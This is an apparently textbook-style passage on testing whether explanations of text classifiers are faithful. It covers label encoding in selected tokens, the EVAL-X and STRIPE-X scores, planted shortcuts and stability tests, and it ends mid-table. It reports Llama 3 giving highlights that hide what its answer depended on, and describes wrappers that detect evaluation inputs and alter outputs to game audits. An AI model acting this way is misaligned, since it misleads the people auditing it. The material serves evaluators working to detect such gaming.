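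Researchers call it encoding when a system conveys the label through its choice of tokens rather than through their meaning. Comparing the selected tokens with human marks would expose a code made of punctuation, but a code can also use words that look like evidence. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses the hypothetical example of reviews that describe both the writer's day and the film. In one, the day was terrible and the film was "not great". "Terrible" is generally a stronger sign of a negative review than "not great", so a selector that has found "not great" may select "terrible" to convey the negative label. The rationale looks plausible even though "terrible" describes the writer's day.

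### Why training can favor a code

Systems like the one Lei and colleagues built pay a penalty for every token they keep. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this penalty can make encoding the best solution. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many tokens as labels, a selector and predictor trained together reach their lowest possible loss by selecting at most one token per text.

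The proof treats the selection as a code. A ten-token review has ten possible one-token selections, and two labels need only two of them. If the system can select three tokens, there are 120 possible selections, enough to encode how confident the prediction should be as well as the label. This assumes that the predictor receives the positions of the selected tokens. If it receives only the tokens themselves, the code must depend on which tokens are selected, such as a full stop for one label and a comma for the other.

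Real training can come close to the best solution, though it may not reach it. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, an existing select-then-predict method, on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. L2X could select only one pixel per image, yet it identified 96.0% of the test digits correctly. One pixel's value can't distinguish ten digits that well, so the pixel's position must have conveyed the digit.

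A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan relevant, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose between the images, then leave the level out of its selection. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in all of them.

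### Scoring selections with a separate model

Jethani and colleagues designed a test called EVAL-X to detect such codes. It uses a separate scoring model, trained on inputs in which a random half of the features are hidden, along with the correct labels. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\big], \qquad r_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)$$

where $m(x, r)$ is the input $x$ with feature $i$ hidden whenever $r_i$ is 0, and $q$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to the correct label $y$. Because the masks are random, they contain no information about the label, and the scoring model has no code to learn. It can learn only what the visible features reveal. The evaluator then gives it the tokens that the system selected. If the system is accurate but the scoring model is not, the selection probably encodes the label.

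For the full stop and the comma, the scoring model would do little better than guessing. The results on the handwritten digits show the same kind of failure.

| Method | Accuracy of the system's own predictor | Accuracy of the EVAL-X scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. The first three methods train the selector and predictor together. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced, trains its predictor on random selections, so the predictor can't adapt to a code. The researchers also applied the four methods to chest X-rays and asked two radiologists to rank the selections for 50 images. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, and L2X had the worst, 3.57. These experiments used images and artificial data, so they show that ordinary training can produce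 encoding but not how often it does so in text classifiers.

Retraining a classifier on the selected tokens would not expose a code, because the new classifier can learn the code too. The predictor in FRESH has the same weakness. It is trained separately from the selector, so training does not encourage a code between them, but the predictor can still learn from any pattern in the selections that happens to correlate with the label.

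EVAL-X's scoring model learns from correct labels, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using such labels in faithfulness tests applies to it. Puli and colleagues note that an evaluator who wants to explain a particular classifier should use labels drawn from that classifier instead.

The masking rate also matters for text. If each token is masked with probability 0.5, an ERASER film review of average length keeps about 387 of its 774 tokens and almost never fewer than 330. A ten-token rationale is then as unlike the scoring model's training inputs as it would be unlike an ordinary classifier's. Drawing a different masking rate for each text, as Madsen and colleagues did when they trained classifiers on masked texts, would add short inputs to the scoring model's training data.

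### A precise definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding by comparing two probabilities. One is the probability of a label given the selected words. The other also takes into account that the system selected exactly those words. A selection encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

Here $v$ is the set of selected positions, $a$ is the words at those positions, and $E_v$ is 1 if the system selected $v$ and 0 otherwise. If half of all reviews are positive and nearly all contain a full stop, a review containing a full stop has a probability of about 0.5 of being positive. If we also know that the system selected the full stop, that probability rises to nearly 1.

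The definition also covers much less suspicious selections. Suppose "superb" appears in 100 reviews, of which 80 are positive and 20 complain that a superb cast was wasted. A system highlights "superb" in the positive reviews and "wasted" in the others. A review that contains "superb" has a 0.8 probability of being positive, but a review in which the system highlights "superb" is certain to be positive. The system therefore encodes, even though most readers would be satisfied with its highlights.

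Puli and colleagues count this as a fault because a reader who sees only "superb" can't tell that the system also checked for "wasted", and may wrongly conclude that "superb" is always enough. But careful human annotators also choose their highlights after reading the whole text, so their rationales would often count as encoding under this definition. For text, asking how much a selection encodes is therefore more useful than asking whether it does.

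### Measuring how much a selection encodes

Puli and colleagues measure the amount with a quantity they call ENCODE-METER. It is the average mutual information between the label and the system's choice, given the selected words, and it is zero only if the selection does not encode. They subtract it from the EVAL-X score to get a new score, STRIPE-X:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_v)\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v)\big]$$

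The first term is the EVAL-X score, expressed as an average log-probability, so zero is perfect and lower values are worse. The weight $\alpha$ controls the penalty for encoding, and Puli and colleagues set it to 20.

One of their examples has three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. When $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ 90% of the time. When $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ 90% of the time. One system selects $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, but never selects $c$. If $a$ is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. If $a$ is 1 and the system selected it, the probability is 0.9, so the selection encodes. The formulas give the following scores.

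| What the system selects | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ when $c$ is 1, $b$ when $c$ is 0 | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always $c$ | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| $c$, and whichever of $a$ and $b$ it points to | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to the last row, which shows everything the system used. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But the proof doesn't cover selections with lower scores. If the system may select only one input, the encoding selection in the top row has the best EVAL-X score available. A benchmark that requires very short rationales can therefore reward encoding even if it uses EVAL-X.

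EVAL-X works even less well when measured by accuracy, because the scoring model would predict that the label equals the selected input and be right 90% of the time for both the top and the bottom row. It is less confident in the top row, but accuracy doesn't measure confidence. ROAR also fails on this example. Once the encoding selection is removed, the remaining inputs contain no information about the label, so the selection gets the best possible ROAR score.

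With a large enough $\alpha$, STRIPE-X ranks every selection that doesn't encode above every one that does. When two labels are equally common, selections that don't encode can't score below −0.69, so a lower score indicates encoding. REAL-X fell below that limit when Puli and colleagues restricted it to one of five simulated inputs, and again when they restricted it to one quarter of an image. In the simulation, it made the same kind of selection as the system in the top row for at least 80% of inputs. Training its predictor on random selections did not prevent encoding.

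These guarantees assume exact probabilities, but in practice other neural networks must estimate them. With $\alpha$ at 20, an error of 0.02 in ENCODE-METER changes the score by 0.40, more than the difference between the best and worst non-encoding selections in the table. Reporting EVAL-X and ENCODE-METER separately is safer than relying on the combined score.

### Encoding in a language model's highlights

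Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations from Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024. They generated 10,000 short reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another. The second sentence of each review was either a confirmation of the first or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked Llama 3 to give the sentiment towards the film and select the words that explained its answer.

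In more than 70% of the reviews, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. For example, when a review described the day as "resplendent" and the film as "hollow", the model selected only "hollow". When the second sentence was an instruction to swap the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". For its five most common selections, EVAL-X was −0.497 and ENCODE-METER was 0.114, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, below the limit of −0.69.

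The prompt had told the model to include all the words it looked at, so Puli and colleagues conclude that the instruction did not prevent encoding. However, it also asked for as few words as possible, and that request may have had more influence on the output. The finding also comes from one model, one prompt and artificial reviews. It still shows how a highlight can mislead without looking odd, because a person who saw "hollow" would guess the right label but would not learn that the prediction depended on the other sentence.

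### Selecting words typical of the predicted label

Hsia and colleagues set out to get good EVAL-X scores with rationales that reveal nothing about how the classifier works. They took the predicted label from a BERT classifier for film reviews and made no other use of the classifier. For each token $t$ in the review, they calculated how much more frequent it was in training reviews with that label $\hat{y}$ than in the others:

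$$\text{ratio}(t) = \frac{\text{frequency of } t \text{ in reviews labeled } \hat{y}}{\text{frequency of } t \text{ in the other reviews}}$$

The rationale consisted of the tokens with the highest ratios. In the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb throughout .", this method would probably select "superb" if the classifier predicted positive and "drags" if it predicted negative, so the rationale would appear to support either prediction.

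The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than 10% under EVAL-X as a sign of encoding.

| Tokens selected | EVAL-X accuracy | Variation over five scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | ±6.4 |
| 5 | 77.6% | ±6.5 |
| 10 | 83.7% | ±5.4 |
| 20 | 89.4% | ±2.6 |
| 50 | 91.7% | ±1.2 |
| 100 | 92.4% | ±0.2 |

EVAL-X flagged the rationales of one and five tokens but not those of ten or more. The ten-token result was so close to the cut-off that some of the five scoring models would probably have flagged those rationales. The test clearly failed at 50 tokens, which is still a small part of an average review.

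The good EVAL-X score for these rationales is justified in one sense, because words that are much more common in positive reviews are evidence of a positive label, and a reader might find them convincing. But the rationales don't provide evidence about the classifier, since any classifier that made the same prediction would get the same rationale. A good EVAL-X score therefore can't establish faithfulness. The selection also leaves out opposing words, which makes mixed reviews look one-sided.

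Hsia and colleagues also tried to exploit the scoring model directly. Anyone with access to it can search a review for a single token that makes it output the desired label, and so match the classifier's accuracy exactly. Keeping the scoring model secret makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Without access, the researchers trained four imitations on the same public data and had them vote on which tokens to select. EVAL-X accuracy was 84.0% for one token, 80.0% for ten and 91.0% for a hundred, compared with 89.0%, 92.5% and 92.5% for the system itself.

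These results are consistent with Puli and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible average log-probability from a perfect scoring model. Hsia and colleagues instead measured accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which depends only on how the predictions are ranked. Puli and colleagues confirmed in simulations that both measures can miss encoding. The search for single tokens succeeds differently, by looking for mistakes in an imperfect scoring model.

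### A wrapper that recognizes shortened texts

Removal tests have a different weakness, which is that the three kinds of input they give the classifier are easy to tell apart: full texts, rationales alone, and texts without their rationales. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper, a program placed around a classifier, that detects the kind of input and changes the output accordingly.

The detector is a BERT model that classifies its input as a full text, a rationale for a specific label, or a text with the rationale for a specific label removed, which makes five classes when there are two labels. The wrapper passes full texts to the original classifier and returns its output unchanged. If it detects a rationale, it reports complete confidence in the matching label. If it detects a text without its rationale, it reports zero confidence in the label that the full text received.

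In the ten-token example, a perfect wrapper would leave the confidence at 0.80 for the full review but change it to 1 for the rationale alone and 0 for the rest of the review. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.25 to 0.80 and sufficiency would improve from 0.10 to −0.20, although the prediction and the highlighted words would stay the same.

Hsia and colleagues tested this with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. The table shows the scores before and after they added the wrapper, with the sign of sufficiency reversed so that lower is better.

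| Rationale | Movie Reviews, comprehensiveness | Movie Reviews, sufficiency | BoolQ, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

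The label F1 stayed at 92.4 on Movie Reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ. Sufficiency improved little for the three real methods on Movie Reviews, partly because the classifier was already confident when given only the rationale. A perfect wrapper would have made every sufficiency score zero or negative, so the detector must have misclassified some inputs.

On Movie Reviews, random tokens had a comprehensiveness of 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME achieved 0.38 without it. The figures for random tokens are identical on the two datasets, so one set may be a copying error. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, because on MultiRC the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random tokens from 0.10 to 0.75 with no change in label F1.

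Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the confidence in the full text and leaves $m(r) - m(x \setminus r)$, which can't exceed 1. For LIME on BoolQ, the wrapper raised this difference from 0.16 to a perfect 1.00, although the classifier was not good at the task.

Training a classifier on incomplete texts doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can put the same wrapper around the improved classifier.

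### Whether deliberate cheating matters

The objection that nobody builds ordinary classifiers with a detector for evaluation inputs is a good one when a researcher compares attribution methods on a classifier trained only to predict labels. That training does not reward a wrapper's behavior, so the possibility of such a detector is no reason to doubt the ERASER results for LIME and attention.

Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark must meet a higher standard because it is meant to make people compete for better scores. They point out that reducing errors on the ImageNet photographs required real advances in computer vision. If people can greatly improve a score without making anything better, the score isn't fit to be a benchmark. On this view, people who optimize such a metric within the rules aren't cheating, and the metric is at fault.

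Hsia and colleagues' argument is strongest when developers choose or train systems by their faithfulness scores. If a developer adds a term to the training loss that rewards high comprehensiveness, the classifier could raise its score by relying more heavily on the highlighted words, or by learning to be less confident whenever words are missing from a text. In the second case, training would produce the equivalent of a wrapper without anyone intending it. A company that has to pass an audit would have a motive to build one deliberately. Hsia and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who used a similar wrapper to keep LIME and SHAP from identifying a sensitive feature that a classifier relied on.

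The reply is much weaker against encoding, which can occur without a dishonest developer. L2X and REAL-X encoded after ordinary training, and Llama 3 did so when prompted to explain its predictions. Evaluators should therefore check any select-then-predict model for encoding, but they need to check for wrappers only if the system's developers knew the test or trained for it.

### Checks an evaluator can run

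The easiest check for encoding is to list the tokens selected most often for each predicted label, which would make a punctuation code obvious. The evaluator can also apply Puli and colleagues' definition by counting. For each common token, the evaluator compares the share of positive predictions among all texts that contain it with the share among texts in which the system selected it. A rise from 50% to 100% for a comma is a problem, though a rise from 80% to 100% for "superb" may be harmless.

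To check for position codes, the evaluator replaces every selected token with the same placeholder, blanks out the rest of the text, and trains a small classifier to predict the system's label from the resulting pattern. If this classifier does clearly better than always guessing the most common label, the number or position of the selected tokens conveys information about the label. That may not indicate a code, since a toxicity classifier should select more words in toxic comments than in harmless ones. To test whether the number of selected tokens explains the result, the evaluator can repeat the check on rationales of equal length.

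It also helps to edit words outside the rationale and rerun the whole system, including the selector. Testing only the predictor would show no change, because it never receives those words. If changing an unselected sentence moves the highlight and reverses the label, as swapping the adjectives did for Llama 3, the rationale has left out text that affected the label.

An evaluator who uses EVAL-X should report average log-probability as well as accuracy, and should train several scoring models on data that includes short inputs. Words chosen for how often they occur with the label make a useful baseline. If a system's rationales score no better than this baseline, EVAL-X provides no reason to think that the rationales reveal more than the predicted label and some words that usually go with it.

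An evaluator can check for a wrapper that detects removed tokens by removing random tokens from the same system's inputs, varying the share removed, and switching between deletion and mask tokens. A detector trained on one format may fail on another, and confidence that jumps to almost exactly 0 or 1 is suspicious. But a developer who expects these variations can train the detector on them too.

A test is harder to detect when its sentences are complete and natural. In the ten-token review, a person could change only "superb" to "adequate". A wrapper would probably treat the edited review as a full text and pass it to the original classifier. If deleting the evidence nearly always eliminates the system's confidence, but replacing it with neutral words hardly affects that confidence, the deletion scores probably reflect a reaction to the test format. People have to write or check the edits,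 but a hundred texts would be enough to reveal a difference as large as that between 0.18 and 0.89.

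## Checking the faithfulness tests against planted evidence and each other

A faithfulness test can mislead even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Checking one is hard because nobody knows which words an ordinary neural classifier relied on. Researchers have therefore built classifiers for which they know the answer, or looked for weaker signs that a test works.

### Planting a shortcut

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues applied four attribution methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for one film-review sentence. One method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a score in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names would not know which method to trust.

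Special tokens, including two written #0 and #1, were added to the vocabulary and made to determine the label in three ways, so that the correct answer was known.

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1 |
| Token in context | #0 or #1 determines the label, but only if another special token is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | Both #0 and #1 are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label |

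The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts. Earlier studies found that BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" is not evidence by itself, and word order matters.

Bastings and colleagues copied texts from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set each label by the rule. The copies made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so the classifier also saw that token where it did not affect the label.

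They then checked that a classifier trained on the mixed data labeled new texts containing the shortcut almost perfectly, and that one trained only on the original data did no better than chance on them. Across three datasets (SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity), the first classifier scored at least 99.7% and the second 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

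A good attribution method should rank the planted tokens first. With $k$ planted tokens in each text $x$ of a test set $D$, the main score is

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

Suppose a text contains the ordered pair #0 and #1, and a method ranks #0 first and #1 fifth. Its precision is 1/2, because only one planted token is in the top two. A second score, the rank, is the position of the lowest-ranked planted token, which is 5 here.

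The next table averages the precision over the three datasets. A network represents each token by a list of numbers, so a token's gradient is also a list, which the evaluator must reduce to one score. "Gradient length" is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and "gradient average" is the mean of the entries. "Gradient times input" multiplies each entry by the matching number in the token's list and adds up the results.

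| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | Recurrent: single token | Recurrent: in context | Recurrent: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
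| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The integrated gradients start from mask tokens for BERT and from zeros for the recurrent network. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

Gradient length was almost perfect for BERT, but for the recurrent network it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input did nearly the opposite. A method that works on one architecture therefore needs to be tested again on another. On the recurrent network, three methods scored 1.00 on the single-token shortcut, so it was too easy a test to distinguish them.

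Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. On the single-token shortcut, averaging the entries of the gradient for BERT lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.41, because positive and negative entries cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used averaged scores, found planted tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time. It is therefore essential that papers reporting results for "gradients" state how they reduced them to one number.

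Gradient length clearly beat LIME with BERT and two-token shortcuts, whereas LIME usually beat gradients on comprehensiveness in ERASER. These findings don't contradict each other, because the classifiers and data were different. Removal tests such as comprehensiveness also resemble LIME's own procedure, which gives it an advantage it doesn't have with planted tokens.

### What planted tokens leave open

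A planted token determines the label, while the evidence in a real review usually consists of many words that each shift the probability a little. A method could therefore find a decisive token reliably but still rank ten weak ones poorly. The protocol also doesn't specify how the other words in the text should be ranked. Bastings and colleagues add that highlights don't reveal a classifier's logic; for example, someone who sees #0 and #1 highlighted can't tell that their order matters.

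Their checks also don't show that the classifier learned the token-in-context rule. Every text in the test set with planted shortcuts contains both special tokens, so a classifier that ignored the context token and used only #0 or #1 would still score 100%. A faithful ranking for that classifier might have a precision of only 0.5. BERT's gradients were large for both tokens, which suggests that it used both, but this evidence comes from one of the methods under test. Running the classifier on texts with only one of the tokens would show whether it uses both.

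All the figures come from one training run per classifier, on English texts with two labels. Differences of a few points between methods may not reappear in a second run.

An evaluator can also use planted shortcuts to check a removal test, by calculating both precision and comprehensiveness for several attribution methods on a classifier with a known shortcut. If comprehensiveness ranks gradient times input above gradient length for a BERT classifier like the ones in the table, the ranking is wrong. It is best to plant ordinary words, such as actors' names, as well as artificial tokens, because a network may process a symbol differently if it was absent from pretraining.

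### Telling real explanations from random ones

Planting evidence requires a new classifier. A check that takes less work is whether a test can at least distinguish a real explanation from random scores. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) developed this check in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* after finding that tests contradicted each other. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked leave-one-out's explanation first of four and LIME's last, while a decision-flip test reversed those two positions.

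They define the diagnosticity of a test $F$ as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations, $u$ and $v$:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is actually more faithful, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $F$ scores it as more faithful. Estimating this probability requires pairs in which the better explanation is known. Chan and colleagues took $u$ from a real attribution method and gave every token in $v$ a random score between 0 and 1. A random explanation will occasionally be the better one by luck, but they prove that if the probability of this is below $\varepsilon$ for every pair, the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, for example, a measured 75% would mean a true value between 70% and 80%, apart from sampling error.

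They tested six measures on 8,000 pairs for each classifier and dataset. The table averages the results over SST, IMDb and AG News. The CNN is a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words.

| Test | BERT | CNN | Classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: adds tokens back, least important first, and correlates importance with probability | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
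| Correlation: removes each token separately and correlates its importance with the effect | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top token changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The 8.1% in the last row is low mostly because of ties, not because random explanations usually won. Removing one token rarely changes the label, so the real and the random explanation usually both fail the test, and a tie counts against the test. Yes-or-no tests will always do badly on this measure, though their results may still be useful when averaged over many texts.

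Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they combine the best scores with few runs of the classifier. That is a reasonable choice among these six, but the 76.7% score is harder to interpret. Some of the "real" explanations came from averaged gradients, which found only about 41% of the planted tokens in BERT. That is far better than the roughly 5% expected by chance for one token in a 20-word sentence, but in many individual texts such an explanation may be hardly more faithful than a random one. The missing 23% therefore includes errors from both the test and the attribution methods.

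The figure also depends heavily on how the test is calculated. The normalized version of comprehensiveness that Zhao and Aletras tested scored only about half as high, perhaps partly because of ties. Their results varied more between datasets than between attribution methods, so a test that does well on film reviews needs to be checked again before use on medical records.

Even a diagnosticity of 100% would be a modest achievement, because evaluators rarely need help choosing between LIME and random numbers. They need help choosing between methods such as LIME and integrated gradients, and a test can pass the easy comparison but fail this harder one. For a better reference, Chan and colleagues suggest that later work use simple models such as linear regression, whose weights show exactly what the models rely on.

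### Editing what a model knows

Random scores are also a weak comparison because nobody would mistake them for a serious explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created unfaithful explanations that look as sensible as the faithful ones. They studied language models that explain their answers in sentences, so their results don't apply directly to highlighted tokens, but the same design could be used to test them.

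Suppose one copy of a model answers as if Berlin were the capital of France, and another as if London were. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy but not the second. For the first copy, a good test should score this explanation higher than the one that names London. Zaman and Srivastava mostly made such copies by putting the false fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves to match the edits.

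The study applied seven tests to two models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), on four tasks. No test beat the chance level of 0.50 for every model and task. The most reliable test, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly better than chance in five of the eight model-task pairs, with scores between 0.51 and 0.61. Replacing the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 for Qwen on simple factual questions but only 0.280 for Gemma on the same questions. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, no test was significantly better than chance.

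Ties again explain the lowest scores. The dots test scored 0.824 when it measured the change in probability, but 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed.

The answer key in this experiment isn't perfect either. If an edit has worked, the matching explanation should be less surprising to the model than the other one. This was nearly always true for simple facts, but it was true less than half the time for analogies about capitals and cities, perhaps because the edits conflicted with facts the models had learned well. One test scored 0.939 for Gemma on those analogies, but if the edits failed, that score may have come from ranking the wrong explanation higher.

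An evaluator could train two sentiment classifiers, one with "Spielberg" planted as a sign of a positive review and the other with "Hitchcock". Both should predict positive for a review that mentions both directors. Highlighting "Spielberg" would be faithful only to the first classifier, so it should score better on a removal test with that classifier than with the second. Highlighting "Hitchcock" would look just as convincing, so plausibility could not influence the result.

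### Rewording the text

Another kind of test rewords the text without changing its meaning, instead of removing parts of it, and checks whether the importance ranking stays the same. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) scores faithfulness this way. Its task is filling in a hidden word, as in "The country [hidden] is located directly to the east of Belgium", rather than text classification.

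The benchmark has 3,060 pairs of original and reworded texts in English and 2,911 in Chinese, covering grammar, word meaning, factual knowledge, commonsense reasoning and arithmetic. Annotators reworded the texts in three ways:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Add, delete or replace a word that should not matter | "Unfortunately" at the start of a sentence |
| Replace an important word with a related one | "Stabbed" becomes "pierced" |
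| Change the sentence structure | "The man's eyes were stabbed by broken glass" becomes "the broken glass stabbed the man's eyes" |

To compare the two rankings, the evaluator takes the top $i$ tokens of each, finds the share they have in common, and averages this share over every $i$ from 1 to the number of tokens $n$:

$$\text{MAP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|O_{1:i} \cap R_{1:i}|}{i}$$

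$O_{1:i}$ contains the top $i$ tokens of the original text, and $R_{1:i}$ contains the top $i$ tokens of the reworded text. MAP stands for mean average precision, but it differs from the average precision that evaluators use to compare a ranking with human marks.

Suppose the original ranking is A B C D and the ranking after rewording is B A D C.

| Top tokens compared | Original | Reworded | Share in common |
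|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | B, A | 1 |
| 3 | A, B, C | B, A, D | 0.67 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C | 1 |

The average is 0.67, only slightly above the 0.625 that two unrelated rankings of the same four tokens would average. Chance agreement is this high because long lists drawn from the same tokens are bound to overlap. For $n$ tokens, the chance level is $(n+1)/2n$, so it approaches 0.5 as texts get longer. Even a complete reversal, D C B A, would score 0.42.

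The next table gives the results for four models on the Chinese texts, averaged over the five subject areas.

| Model | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| ERNIE-base | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| ERNIE-large | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Attention was more stable than integrated gradients for every model in every subject area. Shen and colleagues conclude that attention is more faithful and that the models' explanations are fairly faithful overall. The second conclusion seems too generous for integrated gradients on ERNIE-large, where its score of 0.55 is close to what unrelated rankings of the same tokens would get by chance. That chance level is somewhat lower when the rewording replaces words, because a replaced word can't match.

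The first conclusion doesn't follow either, because a method can be stable without revealing anything about the model. Ranking tokens alphabetically, for example, would be very stable under most rewordings. Attention could similarly be stable if much of it goes to punctuation whatever the prediction. In ERASER, removing the tokens with the most attention often had little more effect than removing random ones.

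A faithful ranking can also be unstable. The test assumes that the model works in the same way before and after the rewording, an assumption Shen and colleagues attribute to human intuition. If a model reacts strongly to "stabbed" but hardly to "pierced", a faithful ranking has to change when one word replaces the other. They expect the evidence to change when annotators replace an important word, yet the formula penalizes that change. Rankings were least stable after changes to the sentence structure, which also affected the models' accuracy most, so the explanations may have reflected a real change in how the models handled the text.

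In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the average similarity of SHAP explanations for SST-2 reviews with the same label, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also measured how much confidence fell after they masked the five highest-ranked tokens.

| Classifier | Similarity of explanations | Fall in confidence |
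|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.0199 |

RoBERTa's explanations were more consistent, but masking their top tokens had only an eighth of the effect. Raw falls in confidence aren't comparable between classifiers, so this doesn't prove that RoBERTa's explanations were worse. It is also unclear why explanations of different reviews should be alike, since one reviewer may write "superb" and another "gripping". The figures do show that one score can't replace the other. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) measures stability by how much each token's score varies across slightly altered copies of the input, and tests faithfulness separately.

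Stability tests are most useful for flagging possible failures. If a rewording leaves the classifier's probability unchanged but completely reorders the token ranking, the evaluator should run a removal test on both versions. If removing the top-ranked tokens changes the probability in only one version, the attribution method has probably failed on the other.

### Opposite rankings from three criteria

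Two tests can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same rationales in opposite orders, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that a third criterion, infidelity, can conflict with both. Infidelity treats each importance score as a prediction of how much the output will change when the input changes:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [\,m(x) - m(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

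Here $\phi$ contains the importance scores, $I$ is a change to the input, and $m$ is the probability of the predicted label. If each change removes one word, infidelity is the average squared difference between a word's score and the drop in probability from removing it. Lower infidelity is better. A hard selection has no scores to compare, so infidelity applies only to soft scores.

Suppose that only three words in the review "A superb cast, a wonderful script and a fun ending" affect the classifier. "Superb" and "wonderful" are nearly interchangeable, and "fun" adds 0.10 regardless of which other words are present.

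| Words left in the text | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| superb, wonderful, fun | 0.95 |
| superb, fun | 0.95 |
| wonderful, fun | 0.93 |
| superb, wonderful | 0.85 |
| superb | 0.85 |
| wonderful | 0.83 |
| fun | 0.55 |
| none of them | 0.45 |

One explanation scores each word by the effect of removing it alone. The other uses Shapley values (which SHAP estimates), averaging a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. "Superb" contributes 0.40 if added before "wonderful" and 0.02 if added after, so its Shapley value is 0.21.

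| | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
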